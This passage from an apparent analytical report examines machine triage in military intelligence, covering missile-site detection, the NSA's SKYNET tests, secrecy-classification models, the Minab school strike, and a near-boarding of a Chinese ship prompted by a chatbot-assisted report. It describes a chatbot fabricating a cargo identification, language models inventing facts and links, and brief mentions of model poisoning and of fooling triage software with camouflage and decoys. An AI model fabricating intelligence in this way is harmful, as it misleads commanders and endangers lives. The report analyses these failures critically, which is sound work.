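The shortlist contained 15 of the 16 real sites, so the machine's recall was 94 per cent and its precision was 0.7 per cent. The machine reduced the area to search by a factor of about 660, and people then rejected nearly all of the false alarms. The experiment is strong evidence for using machines and people together, but it does not show that a machine can find missile sites alone. The 42 minutes include only the novices' time. The model took about 13 hours to process the images, not counting the time the team spent preparing the data and training it.

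The missing site shows why an agency has to test the whole process as well as the model. The model had detected the site with 99.999 per cent confidence, but it had flagged only one square there. The grouping software discarded isolated detections, so nobody reviewing the shortlist could have found the site. The novices also rejected real sites five times between them, and one novice made four of these errors.

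With only 16 sites, each one changes recall by about six percentage points. The team did not have the same people search with and without the machine, so the experiment can't show how much it would help a particular analyst. One of the two experienced reviewers was an author of the study and had prepared the briefing. The true number of sites was also uncertain. The team's original list had only 14, and the students found two more by eye. Marcum and colleagues are extremely confident there were no others, since several people had searched independently, but a site that everybody missed would not have affected the scores.

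The study also shows that a model can perform differently in a laboratory and over a large area. In laboratory tests, which used four pictures without a missile site for every picture with one, the model's average accuracy was 98.2 per cent. At the stricter threshold used for the search, its false-positive rate in the laboratory was 1.6 per cent. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 315,000 of the 19.7 million squares, but it flagged only about 9,300. The model was much better at rejecting ordinary landscape than the laboratory result suggested, perhaps because the laboratory pictures without a site came from places only five kilometres from one. Precision in the search was still below 1 per cent because missile sites are rare.

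Better models have since reduced the number of false alarms. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, searched the same area with a newer model, which found all 16 sites and produced 354 candidates instead of about 2,100. They then used other models to detect the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads and launcher vehicles, and combined the results. This reduced errors by more than 85 per cent while still finding all 16 sites. The team measured this improvement on the same 16 sites, and did not show that it would hold in another country. They also estimate that a detector with an average accuracy of 99 per cent would make 88,000 errors in an area of 10,000 square kilometres, about the size of Lebanon.

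Missile sites are large and don't move, and the images in these experiments were good. Project Maven's models have a harder task because they look for vehicles in drone video, in all kinds of weather. According to press reports from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data for the comparison with human analysts. The percentages leave out false alarms, so they can't be used to calculate precision, and the models may have improved since. The drop in snow suggests that a single average is a poor guide to performance in particular conditions.

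### Finding couriers in phone records

In the 2010s, leaked slides showed how the NSA had tested SKYNET, a system that searched Pakistani phone records for people who might be carrying messages for terrorist groups. The slides, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET*, are a rare public record of an intelligence agency's own error rates.

The NSA had the phone and SIM card numbers of seven known couriers. It removed one courier at a time, trained a model to tell the other six from other Pakistanis, and checked whether the model could find the one it had not seen. For comparison, it used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. The copy of the slides kept by EFF (2015), a digital rights group, reports a "very low" false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent when the model missed half of the couriers.

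The false-alarm rate is more reliable than the miss rate. It comes from 100,000 phones, about 180 of which the model wrongly flagged, so it is a fairly precise estimate for phones like those. The miss rate comes from only seven people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would wrongly flag about 99,000 people, because the NSA had records on about 55 million phone users, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The slides also mention a false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent in some tests, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), which would still be 4,400 people. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000 and the system found half of them, couriers would make up about 0.5 per cent of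 the people flagged at the higher rate and about 10 per cent at the lower one.

The choice of comparison group also affected the results. In early experiments, the NSA could set the threshold so that the miss and false alarm rates were both between 10 and 20 per cent. The slides describe performance as "much worse" when the comparison group consisted of phones seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except possibly Afghanistan. This was probably a fairer test, because the NSA had to distinguish couriers in Pakistan from other people who live and travel there.

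Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because he thought a flaw in the training made the results unsound. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports his criticism, but its title goes well beyond the evidence in the slides. The slides describe tests, and high error rates in a test don't show that the United States attacked anyone because of a score. Popular Science adds that the slides may date from 2011 or 2012 and that nobody outside the agency knows whether it later improved or abandoned the system. Analysts who investigate each name further might find some use for a list with a precision of 0.5 per cent, but using it as a list of targets would be indefensible.

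### Predicting how secret a document is

Several research teams have trained models to predict a document's secrecy level from its text. This task differs from finding important intelligence, but the material is similar to what agencies sort, and declassified archives let outsiders measure the results.

In September 2025, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, released a study of this kind, Gelbard and Hamilton's *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*. It compared older text-sorting methods with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The best transformer, DeBERTa, found more than 70 per cent of the Top Secret documents and had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each secrecy level) of 0.75. The older methods found fewer of the Top Secret documents, which are the ones an agency would least want to mislabel.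 Their overall accuracy was still similar because Top Secret documents were rare.

The MIT team used a public collection of 2,450 declassified documents. Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, who describe the collection in *DISC*, built it from American papers about Afghanistan, China and the Philippines, mostly from the Cold War. Only 146 of the documents had been Top Secret. If the MIT team kept a fifth of the collection for testing, which is a common choice, the test would have included about 29 of these, and missing one would have lowered recall for Top Secret documents by more than three percentage points.

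Of the 146 rare documents, 132 are about China, 13 are about Afghanistan and one is about the Philippines. A model could therefore improve its score on this archive by learning that documents about China are more likely to be Top Secret. Relying on that pattern might do harm in an agency whose most sensitive work is about Iran.

A more obvious shortcut is to use the secrecy markings on the page. Secret documents usually have their secrecy level stamped on them or written in the text, and these markings can remain when software converts the scanned page to text. A model that has learned to look for the words "TOP SECRET" will get an excellent score but be useless on a new document that nobody has marked yet. Gelbard and Hamilton list these remaining markings among the problems they had to deal with, along with scanning errors and the small number of Top Secret documents. They also warn that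 human labels are uncertain and that they had too little data for firm conclusions.

One of Bass and colleagues' models marked a text about Taiwan's air defences as classified, although the archive listed it as unclassified. They concluded that the archive was probably wrong, because information about military capabilities is normally secret. They may be right, but the text could also have come from public reporting, which would make the original label correct. Their models' F1 scores for distinguishing classified from unclassified documents ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. These scores differ greatly from the MIT result partly because separating two categories is easier than separating several levels of secrecy.

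### What language models add

A model like DeBERTa reads a document and produces a label. The language models behind chatbots generate text, and an agency can ask them to label a document without building a special system. Sariçiçek and Dener (2026) compared the two approaches at assigning secrecy levels in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*. They used 9,005 American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks and 24,706 documents from the State Department's published history of American foreign policy. Before training, they used rules to remove secrecy markings from the text, so the models had to rely on the content.

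The specialised model labelled 96 per cent of the cables and 92 per cent of the historical documents correctly. The researchers also further trained three text-generating models, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, on the same task. None got more than 57 per cent right in the main experiment, and the best result after further adjustments was 64 per cent.

Sariçiçek and Dener call this gap "structural", but their evidence doesn't support such a strong word. The three language models are free to download and small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all were old by 2026. The team trained them with a method that changes only a small part of each model, whereas it designed the specialised model for this task and tuned its thresholds for each secrecy level. The result is a good reason not to assume that a general language model will beat a small, purpose-built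 one. We can infer very little from it about the much larger commercial models that the Pentagon uses, whose error rates on intelligence work remain secret.

The rarity of important intercepts would remain a problem even with better models. Suppose a leading language model screened the 100,000 intercepts with a recall of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It would find 99 of the important intercepts and produce 999 false alarms, so its precision would be 9 per cent. That is much better than the 2 per cent in the first example, but analysts would still find nothing important in about ten out of eleven flagged items.

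When a language model answers a question from many documents, evaluators need to measure both its recall, which is the share of relevant documents it uses, and whether its citations support its statements. Suppose an analyst asks about an enemy brigade and gives the model 200 reports, ten of which are relevant. The model writes twelve statements, each with a citation. A colleague finds that the cited reports support eleven of them, so 92 per cent of the citations are correct. But the answer may draw on only six of the ten relevant reports, a recall of 60 per cent, and one of the four it left out may say that the brigade has no fuel. To measure recall, somebody has to know in advance which reports are relevant.

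### From open tests to secret material

Precision measured in an open test applies to an agency's own work only if the base rate is similar, and it rarely is. More than half of the documents in the collection the MIT team used had been classified Secret or Top Secret. In a stream of raw intercepts, the important items may be one in a thousand or fewer.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the base rate, so they should carry over better, but only if the new material resembles the old. Sariçiçek and Dener describe an earlier experiment by Hart and colleagues, who built software to recognise companies' confidential documents. The first version wrongly flagged 87 per cent of documents that did not come from a company. That would have made it unusable in practice, and tests on company documents alone would not have revealed the problem. The rate fell below 0.1 per cent after the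 team added a second stage that used extra information about each document.

Secret systems may also be better than the public experiments suggest. Agencies have sharper images than those sold commercially, and many more expert-labelled examples. They can also build models for a single region. In the Missouri study, the model trained only on Chinese missile sites had an average accuracy of 98.2 per cent on Chinese sites. A model trained on sites worldwide scored 96.4 per cent on its own, more varied test, despite having more than twenty times as many examples. Marcum and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of sites in the worldwide collection. An agency with good data on one country could benefit in the same way, but its model might do worse in a war elsewhere.

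The documents in the secrecy experiments also differ from intercepts because officials wrote them in formal English for readers they trusted. People who expect to be overheard may use slang, code words or lies. The researchers could check their results against each document's official secrecy level, but intercepts have no official level of importance, and analysts may disagree about which ones matter or find out only later. For example, the NSA intercepted two vague messages just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an analyst could have defended giving them a low score at the time.

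## How does machine triage go wrong?

An error rate describes how often a model mislabels items like those in its test. In use, the material may change, the records behind a match may be out of date, and a summary may leave out the doubts in its sources. Some of these faults would occur even if the model labelled everything correctly. Analysts can look for signs of most of them.

### New terrain and new code words

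A model learns which features went with relevant items in the past, and it does worse when those features change. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Suppose an armed group calls its rockets "melons", and analysts have marked hundreds of calls about melons as relevant. If the group then switches to "tyres", the software still transcribes every call correctly, but the new calls resemble ordinary calls to a garage, and their relevance scores fall from 0.85 to 0.30 without any error message.

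With images, the cause may be a different landscape or season, such as the snow in which Project Maven's models did so badly.

The usual sign that triage is going wrong is a change in the number of flagged items that events do not explain. If a district normally yields fifty flagged calls a day but yields twelve during a military build-up reported by other sources, either the group being monitored has stopped talking or the model no longer recognises what its members say. An analyst can often find out which by listening to a few dozen calls that scored just below the threshold for flagging. This check will not catch everything, because a model can give very low scores to calls unlike those it was trained on.

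### Correct matches to wrong records

Much of triage consists of matching a telephone number, a voice or a location to a record, and software can make the correct match to a record that is wrong. If a courier sold his phone two years ago and nobody updated the file, the software will flag every call the new owner makes, and better recognition of the number would not prevent the error.

Records of buildings are especially prone to this error because a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same. An analyst can look for the date when someone last checked what the building was used for. The screen may show only the date when a system last copied or displayed the record, which is no substitute. A conflict with public information, such as a map or a business listing, is another warning sign.

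### The strike on the school in Minab

The American strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, is a well-documented example of a stale record. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least 123 children were killed. The Pentagon has not published its findings. Most of the available information about the target data comes from unnamed officials, satellite images and the school's public presence.

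In 2013 the school and a Revolutionary Guard naval base were part of one compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that it also had a website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

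American records still described the site as a naval facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the database the military uses to develop targets. People familiar with the inquiry described the analyst's remark in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They said that the building came up for review several more times in later years and that nobody corrected the database.

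The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years late, and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees both, had historically paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, The New York Times (2026) reported. As war approached, analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites like this one largely unverified, according to CNN reporting cited in Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026).

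The systems contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, for "expediency", according to sources quoted in Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Such warnings identify old records, which may still be correct. Much of the data behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old, so the same warning probably appeared beside many real military sites. Commanders could not have picked out the school without having someone check many of the flagged records.

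Newer pictures might not have been enough. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence and the playground had appeared. If so, the imagery already showed both, and the description attached to it was outdated. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting who called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated imagery is common in operations and that the first intelligence a targeter receives is "just the start" of the work.

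Several later checks could have caught the mistake. The military can test the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone started it for this site. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. The officials who described these cuts did not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

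### What is known about AI's role at Minab

Accounts of AI's part in the strike changed during 2026. In March, Semafor's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. Semafor added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. That may be true of software told to look for schools, but no account suggests that anyone gave such an instruction.

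In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the site went into the Maven Smart System with its old military designation, along with other potential targets, and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier wars, and Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why.

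Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies.

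| Claim about AI at Minab | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The site passed through Maven and became a recommended target | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry say so; no published document confirms it |
| Some staff relied too heavily on Maven | The same officials allege it; they have not said who or how many |
| Maven malfunctioned | Palantir denies it; no public evidence of a malfunction |
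| A computer-vision model mistook the school for a naval base | Not shown; the error was already in the target record |
| Claude selected the school | Not shown; The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets |

The March and September accounts are compatible. People left a false description in the database, and according to the officials, Maven then quickly passed it on. It is not publicly known whether Maven also displayed the databases' warnings. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, argues that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so feeding one old data is a failure to configure it properly. The argument is plausible, but it describes what such platforms can do in general, not how Central Command had set up Maven.

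The investigator's report reached Central Command in April. Pentagon officials plan to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had shared the investigators' interview findings with only a handful of officers, and that by July it had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review. In the meantime, analysts responsible for other old records may not have learned what went wrong with this one.

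### Misses that nobody reviews

Analysts see every false alarm and complain about it, but missed items stay in storage unnoticed, so an agency can use a triage system for years without knowing its recall. In the University of Missouri's search for missile sites, the researchers would not have known that their software had discarded a confident detection without their existing list of the real sites.

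Random checks take a lot of analysts' time when relevant items are rare. The invented agency receives 100,000 intercepts a day, and its machine leaves five important ones among the 94,910 it does not flag. If analysts read 1,000 of the unflagged intercepts at random, they spend 25 shifts and have about a 5 per cent chance of finding even one of the five. They would have to read about 43,000 to have a 95 per cent chance.

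Analysts therefore tend to discover a silent miss through information from outside the queue. For example, another source reports an event, someone searches the stored material, and they find an unopened intercept about the event with a score of 0.40. An agency that records such discoveries can learn what its model overlooks, except when no other source reported the event.

### Invented facts and invented links

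A language model generates text that fits the patterns it has learned, so it can produce a plausible name, date or grid reference that appears in none of the documents. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a test of this called HalluLens. Leading models fabricated answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and some invented answers about non-existent things up to 94 per cent of the time. The test dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better, and answering short questions differs from summarising reports that an analyst has supplied. For an agency, the width of the range matters more than the exact rates, because good results with one model or task are weak evidence about another.

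Precise detail makes a fabrication more convincing. Kane and Chaudhry worry about fluent recommendations that include coordinates and a ranking of targets. An Anthropic official said in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. A false AI-assisted report has already nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

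Models can also wrongly dismiss real evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a case from March 2026 in which the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified an authentic photograph of the graveyard for Minab's victims as one of an unrelated disaster.

An invented link between two true facts is harder to catch than an invented fact. Suppose one report places a general at a port on Monday, and another describes extra fuel arriving there on Tuesday. The model writes that the general went to oversee the refuelling of the fleet, and cites both reports. A colleague who checks the citations will find the general in one and the fuel in the other, but neither report connects them. Phrases such as "to oversee", "because" or "in preparation for" are warning signs. If no single source contains the connection, it is a hypothesis, and the analyst should label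 it as one even if it is plausible.

### Caveats that disappear

Summaries are short partly because they omit qualifications. An informant's report might read, "A source with indirect access, whose past reporting has been mixed, said the brigade might move by Friday if fuel arrived." A summary might read, "The brigade is preparing to move by Friday." A commander who reads only the summary cannot see that the source heard this from somebody else and has been wrong before, or that the move depends on fuel. A second model that summarises the summary cannot restore these details.

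Combining uncertain statements makes the problem worse. If a conclusion requires three independent judgements to be true, and each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all three are true is only 34 per cent. A summary that calls each judgement "likely" and then calls the conclusion "likely" too is wrong, because the conclusion is probably false.

Rewriting also removes clues about the source. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write a paper on how language models affect thinking, told Defense One that their use "washes away signals about who the author is". Analysts use these signals. A boastful informant and a frightened one may report the same fact in different words, and a model may rewrite both in the same calm prose. Defense One also describes a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The study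 examined a chatbot's default behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about trained analysts.

Hughes and colleagues recommend standard terms for the limitations of AI, so that analysts describe them to ministers and officials in the same way. They also suggest that assessments should be readable by non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. This would make the assessments clearer, but a busy reader may never ask for the detail, so any caveat that could change the decision belongs in the main text.

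An analyst can compare the most confident sentence in a summary with the most confident sentence in its sources. If the summary's sentence is more certain, the summary has left out a caveat. Uniform certainty is also suspicious, because few collections of intelligence are equally reliable on every point.

Caveats can be lost even when no language model is involved. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 caveat to the target record stayed in a separate tool, where the people building the target list did not see it.

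### An adversary who expects a machine to read first

An adversary who knows that software does the first sorting can try to deceive the software, and may succeed with material that would not fool a person. The adversary can make important activity look ordinary, so that it scores below the threshold and no person examines it. The adversary can also take up analysts' time by making unimportant activity look interesting. For example, an analyst who reviews forty items a shift would need two and a half shifts to review a hundred decoys.

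Camouflage is the best-documented cause of failure in machine triage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, and because camouflage also hides vehicles from people, it does not show how many of the missed targets a person would have found.

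Someone could also tamper with the model itself. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael, defending the government's break with Anthropic, said that a rogue developer at a supplier might "poison the model" so that it misled its users. He was describing a risk, not something that had happened.

An analyst has the best chance of noticing deception when different kinds of sources conflict. For example, a unit's radios may go quiet while satellite images show its vehicles moving. A sudden rush of items that all score highly for the same reason is also worth checking. Neither sign proves deception, since units sometimes go quiet without intending to deceive and a real crisis can also produce a sudden rush of items.

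### When analysts' choices retrain the model

Many systems learn from what their users open. The NSA's 2006 plan to rank intercepts by analysts' past behaviour would have worked this way. But analysts can only open what the system shows them, so its training data gradually comes to reflect its own earlier selections.

Suppose two towns produce equally valuable calls, but the model initially ranks calls from the first slightly higher. It fills a forty-call queue with thirty calls from the first town and ten from the second. Analysts find 60 per cent of the calls from each town useful, which gives the model eighteen good examples from the first and six from the second. If it learns from these totals, it will treat the first town as three times as valuable, and tomorrow's queue may contain even fewer calls from the second.

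The agency's statistics may improve even as the model narrows what analysts see. Analysts keep finding useful material near the top of the queue, so precision looks good, but nobody measures what has stopped appearing. The warning sign is that the queue covers fewer places, people and topics, especially when no less is happening in the world. Adding a few randomly chosen items to each day's queue would give the model some evidence that it did not select. The State Department's sample checks on its cable model served a similar purpose.

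### Two reports that share one source

Circular confirmation occurs when two reports seem independent but rest on the same claim. Suppose a computer-vision model labels a lorry as a missile launcher, and an analyst accepts the label and writes a report. A language model at headquarters includes the launcher in a regional summary without citing the source. An analyst at another agency reads the summary and reports that launchers have arrived. The commander now has reports from two agencies, both based on the same mistaken label.

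Mistaking a repeated report for independent evidence can greatly distort a commander's judgement. Suppose the chance that a launcher is present is initially 10 per cent, and a report of one is four times as likely if it is there as if it isn't. One report raises the chance to about 31 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to 64 per cent. If the second report merely repeats the first, the chance is still about 31 per cent, but a commander who counts both will believe it is 64 per cent.

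People can make this mistake without computers, and they may have done so at Minab. Analysts reviewed the building several times after 2019, and a record that has passed several reviews looks well supported. But if each reviewer started from the same designation, the later reviews added little. The public accounts do not describe how the reviewers reasoned, so this is only a possibility.

Language models make copies harder to recognise because they change the wording. Hughes and colleagues interviewed British officials and ran an exercise with senior ones, and found that they were readier to trust intelligence produced with AI if sources that did not use AI corroborated it. That is sensible only if somebody has checked that the corroborating source did not get its information from a machine-made summary.

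Shared errors are often better evidence of copying than shared correct details, since two observers can independently get a location right but will rarely misplace it by the same 300 metres. The same unusual spelling in two reports is also suspicious. The surest check is to trace each claim to its original image or recording and count two claims as one if they come from the same original.

### Which errors would a better model reduce?

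More accurate models would help most with errors in reading the material, and much less with errors in a database or in how people pass information to each other.

| Failure | What a more accurate model would change | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Fewer errors, if the model copes with more varied material | Recent examples and somebody who watches for sudden changes |
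| Wrong records | Nothing, if the model only looks up the record | A correct database, or a comparison of each record with current evidence |
| Silent misses | Fewer misses | Some reading of rejected items |
| Fabrication and false links | Fewer of both | Comparison of each claim with its sources |
| Lost caveats | Fewer omissions | Reports that keep date, source and confidence attached to each claim |
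| Deception | More work for the adversary | Different kinds of source that he cannot easily deceive together |
| Feedback | Little; a model that predicts clicks better may narrow the queue faster | Items in the queue that the model did not choose |
| Circular confirmation | Little | A record of where each claim began |

Machines could still help find errors in the data if people used them for that. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software will compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are wrong, and such a check catches four of them but also raises 50 false alarms. People would then have 54 sites to examine closely instead of 1,000, which is manageable even in a hurry.

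They would also need the authority to delay those strikes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval alone ensures control over AI-enabled decisions. According to CNN's sources, commanders in February already had warnings about old records and approved the strikes without waiting for anyone to check them.

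## How did a false AI-assisted report nearly lead to the boarding of a Chinese ship?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had prepared the report with a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned boarding and cancelled the operation. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

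Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN, so their articles are not independent evidence that it is true. Some also made it more dramatic. CNN described "components of a nuclear weapons program", which could mean something as ordinary as a pump. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* changed this to "nuclear arms on board" in its headline.

### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

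The episode began when US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, reported intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and produced the false identification. The analyst then used AI again to write the findings up as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

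The military's reaction is the better-sourced part of the story. CNN's text, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the plans to intercept the ship to all four sources. Two of them said armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other source, said military aircraft were already in the air. The public accounts do not show how many of the four knew firsthand what the analyst had done.

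Somebody could have caught the error at any of six points:

| Step | Check that could have caught the error | Does the reporting show that anyone made it? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks about the manifest | Read the original reporting, or ask its authors in Hawaii what the cargo was | No |
| The chatbot combines its sources | Open each source and find the passage that identifies the material | No |
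| The analyst uses AI to format the report | Compare the finished text with the original reporting | No |
| The report circulates | Have a second analyst review it before release | No |
| Forces prepare to intercept the ship | Look for evidence that the chatbot had not used, such as port records | No |
| The boarding is about to begin | Examine the intelligence behind the report | Yes, and officials then stopped the operation |

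Someone may have tried to check the report even where the table has a "no". TechRadar notes that there is no information about which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. The command would need to improve its review if a supervisor read the report and found nothing wrong, or introduce one if nobody read it.

Officials corrected the report without boarding the ship, so the government probably had access to the necessary evidence when the analyst wrote the report. A telephone call to Hawaii might have been enough to catch the error.

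### What the chatbot got wrong

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One of its sources called the error a hallucination, meaning a fabrication, but "misidentified" could cover several mistakes. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps. The chatbot might have mistranslated the entry as a different machine. It might have named the pumps correctly but labeled them as equipment for enriching uranium, although food factories use vacuum pumps too. Or it might have connected the pumps to an intercepted conversation about another ship with a similar name. A translator could catch the first mistake and an engineer the second. Catching the third would require comparing the ships' registration numbers.

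The mixture of sources may have made the answer more convincing, because an analyst who sees both open sources and intercepts supporting a claim may think they confirm each other. But if the open sources described the cargo and the intercepts described a nuclear purchase, the chatbot may have invented the link between them.

The claim was also unlikely to begin with, because very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. Even an accurate chatbot checking ships for such parts would raise mostly false alarms. Intelligence staff presumably had a reason to look at this ship's manifest, which would make the claim somewhat more likely, but an alarm this serious still needed a second source.

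### Which tool the analyst used

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. How it got the signals intelligence might indicate which, but accounts differ. Hindustan Times describes the chatbot as combining open sources with material in government holdings, which suggests it had access to secret databases. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it both kinds of material. Any chatbot could have processed text that the analyst pasted in, but pasting secret intercepts into a public one would have been a security breach.

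The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that the tool was GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon advertises as able to format documents. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so the analyst probably did not enter secret intercepts into it, which would have broken the rules. The analyst may have used a different tool, since the Pentagon has agreements with several AI suppliers, which Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists. The analyst may also have used one tool for the question and another for the formatting.

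A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, how often a tool fabricates depends more on the model it uses than on whether it carries a government label. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that older and cheaper chatbots invent answers more often than the newest ones. Without knowing which model was used or how many similar questions it had answered correctly, nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate from this case.

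### A report that looked like any other

Using AI for the layout may have done a lot to convince readers. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the result was the kind of document that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable. The Maritime Executive describes it as "formatted like any other".

The readers had some reason to trust a formal report. An analyst who writes one by hand has to decide what the main claim is, what supports it and how confident to be, which takes time and gives the analyst several chances to notice that the support is missing. A language model can produce the same headings and sober prose in seconds, as easily from a wrong answer as from a right one. The format is therefore much weaker evidence that somebody has thought about the contents, though it used to be decent evidence, and readers may not have adjusted.

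Officials reportedly learned that AI had helped to produce the report only when they looked into it more closely, so either the report wasn't labeled as AI-assisted or they had overlooked the label. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer as a screenshot, somebody would probably have asked where it came from.

A general label such as "prepared with AI" might not have helped much, because readers would soon stop noticing it if most reports carried one. A note attached to the claim itself would be more useful. Few commanders would launch aircraft after reading a note such as "A chatbot identified this cargo. Nobody has compared its answer with the manifest."

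### Who stopped the boarding

CNN credits "officials" with the discovery, without naming them or explaining what made them look again. The Indian Express attributes it to "more experienced analysts" but gives no source for this. The Maritime Executive adds that the ship continued its voyage, also without citing a source.

The reason for the last check affects how worrying the episode is. It can be sensible to send up aircraft before the intelligence is certain, because the ship may get away and aircraft can turn back. If commanders had always planned to examine the evidence before anybody boarded, their procedure worked. If one person happened to ask a question that no procedure required, the military was lucky, and next time nobody may ask. The public accounts are consistent with both explanations.

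The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source, who also called the report "entirely false". (TechRadar and The Indian Express attribute the two phrases to different people, but CNN attributes both to the same person.) An armed boarding would have caused a serious dispute with China. A war would have required further decisions by both governments, and one official's opinion is weak evidence of what they would have decided.

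### Automation bias, haste or poor training?

The episode looks like a commission error, since people acted on wrong advice from a machine. That alone does not show that automation bias caused it. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* attributes the episode to automation bias and "extreme time pressure", but the evidence does not show how much either contributed. Nobody has published the analyst's account or said how long the work took.

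Several explanations are possible, more than one could be true, and each would leave different evidence. If the cause was automation bias, the analyst had time to read the manifest reporting, knew chatbots make mistakes, and accepted the answer anyway. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school have seen people accept a chatbot's answer even when they knew it was wrong. If the cause was haste, the analyst's other reports from the same days, including those written without AI, would probably contain unchecked claims too. If the cause was poor training, the analyst may not have known a chatbot can invent a cargo, or may have thought a government tool had already checked its answers. The analyst may also have been unable to open the intercepts the chatbot used, in which case even a careful person could not have checked everything.

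The commanders made a different mistake. They trusted an analyst and a familiar kind of document, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless somebody had told them that AI was involved.

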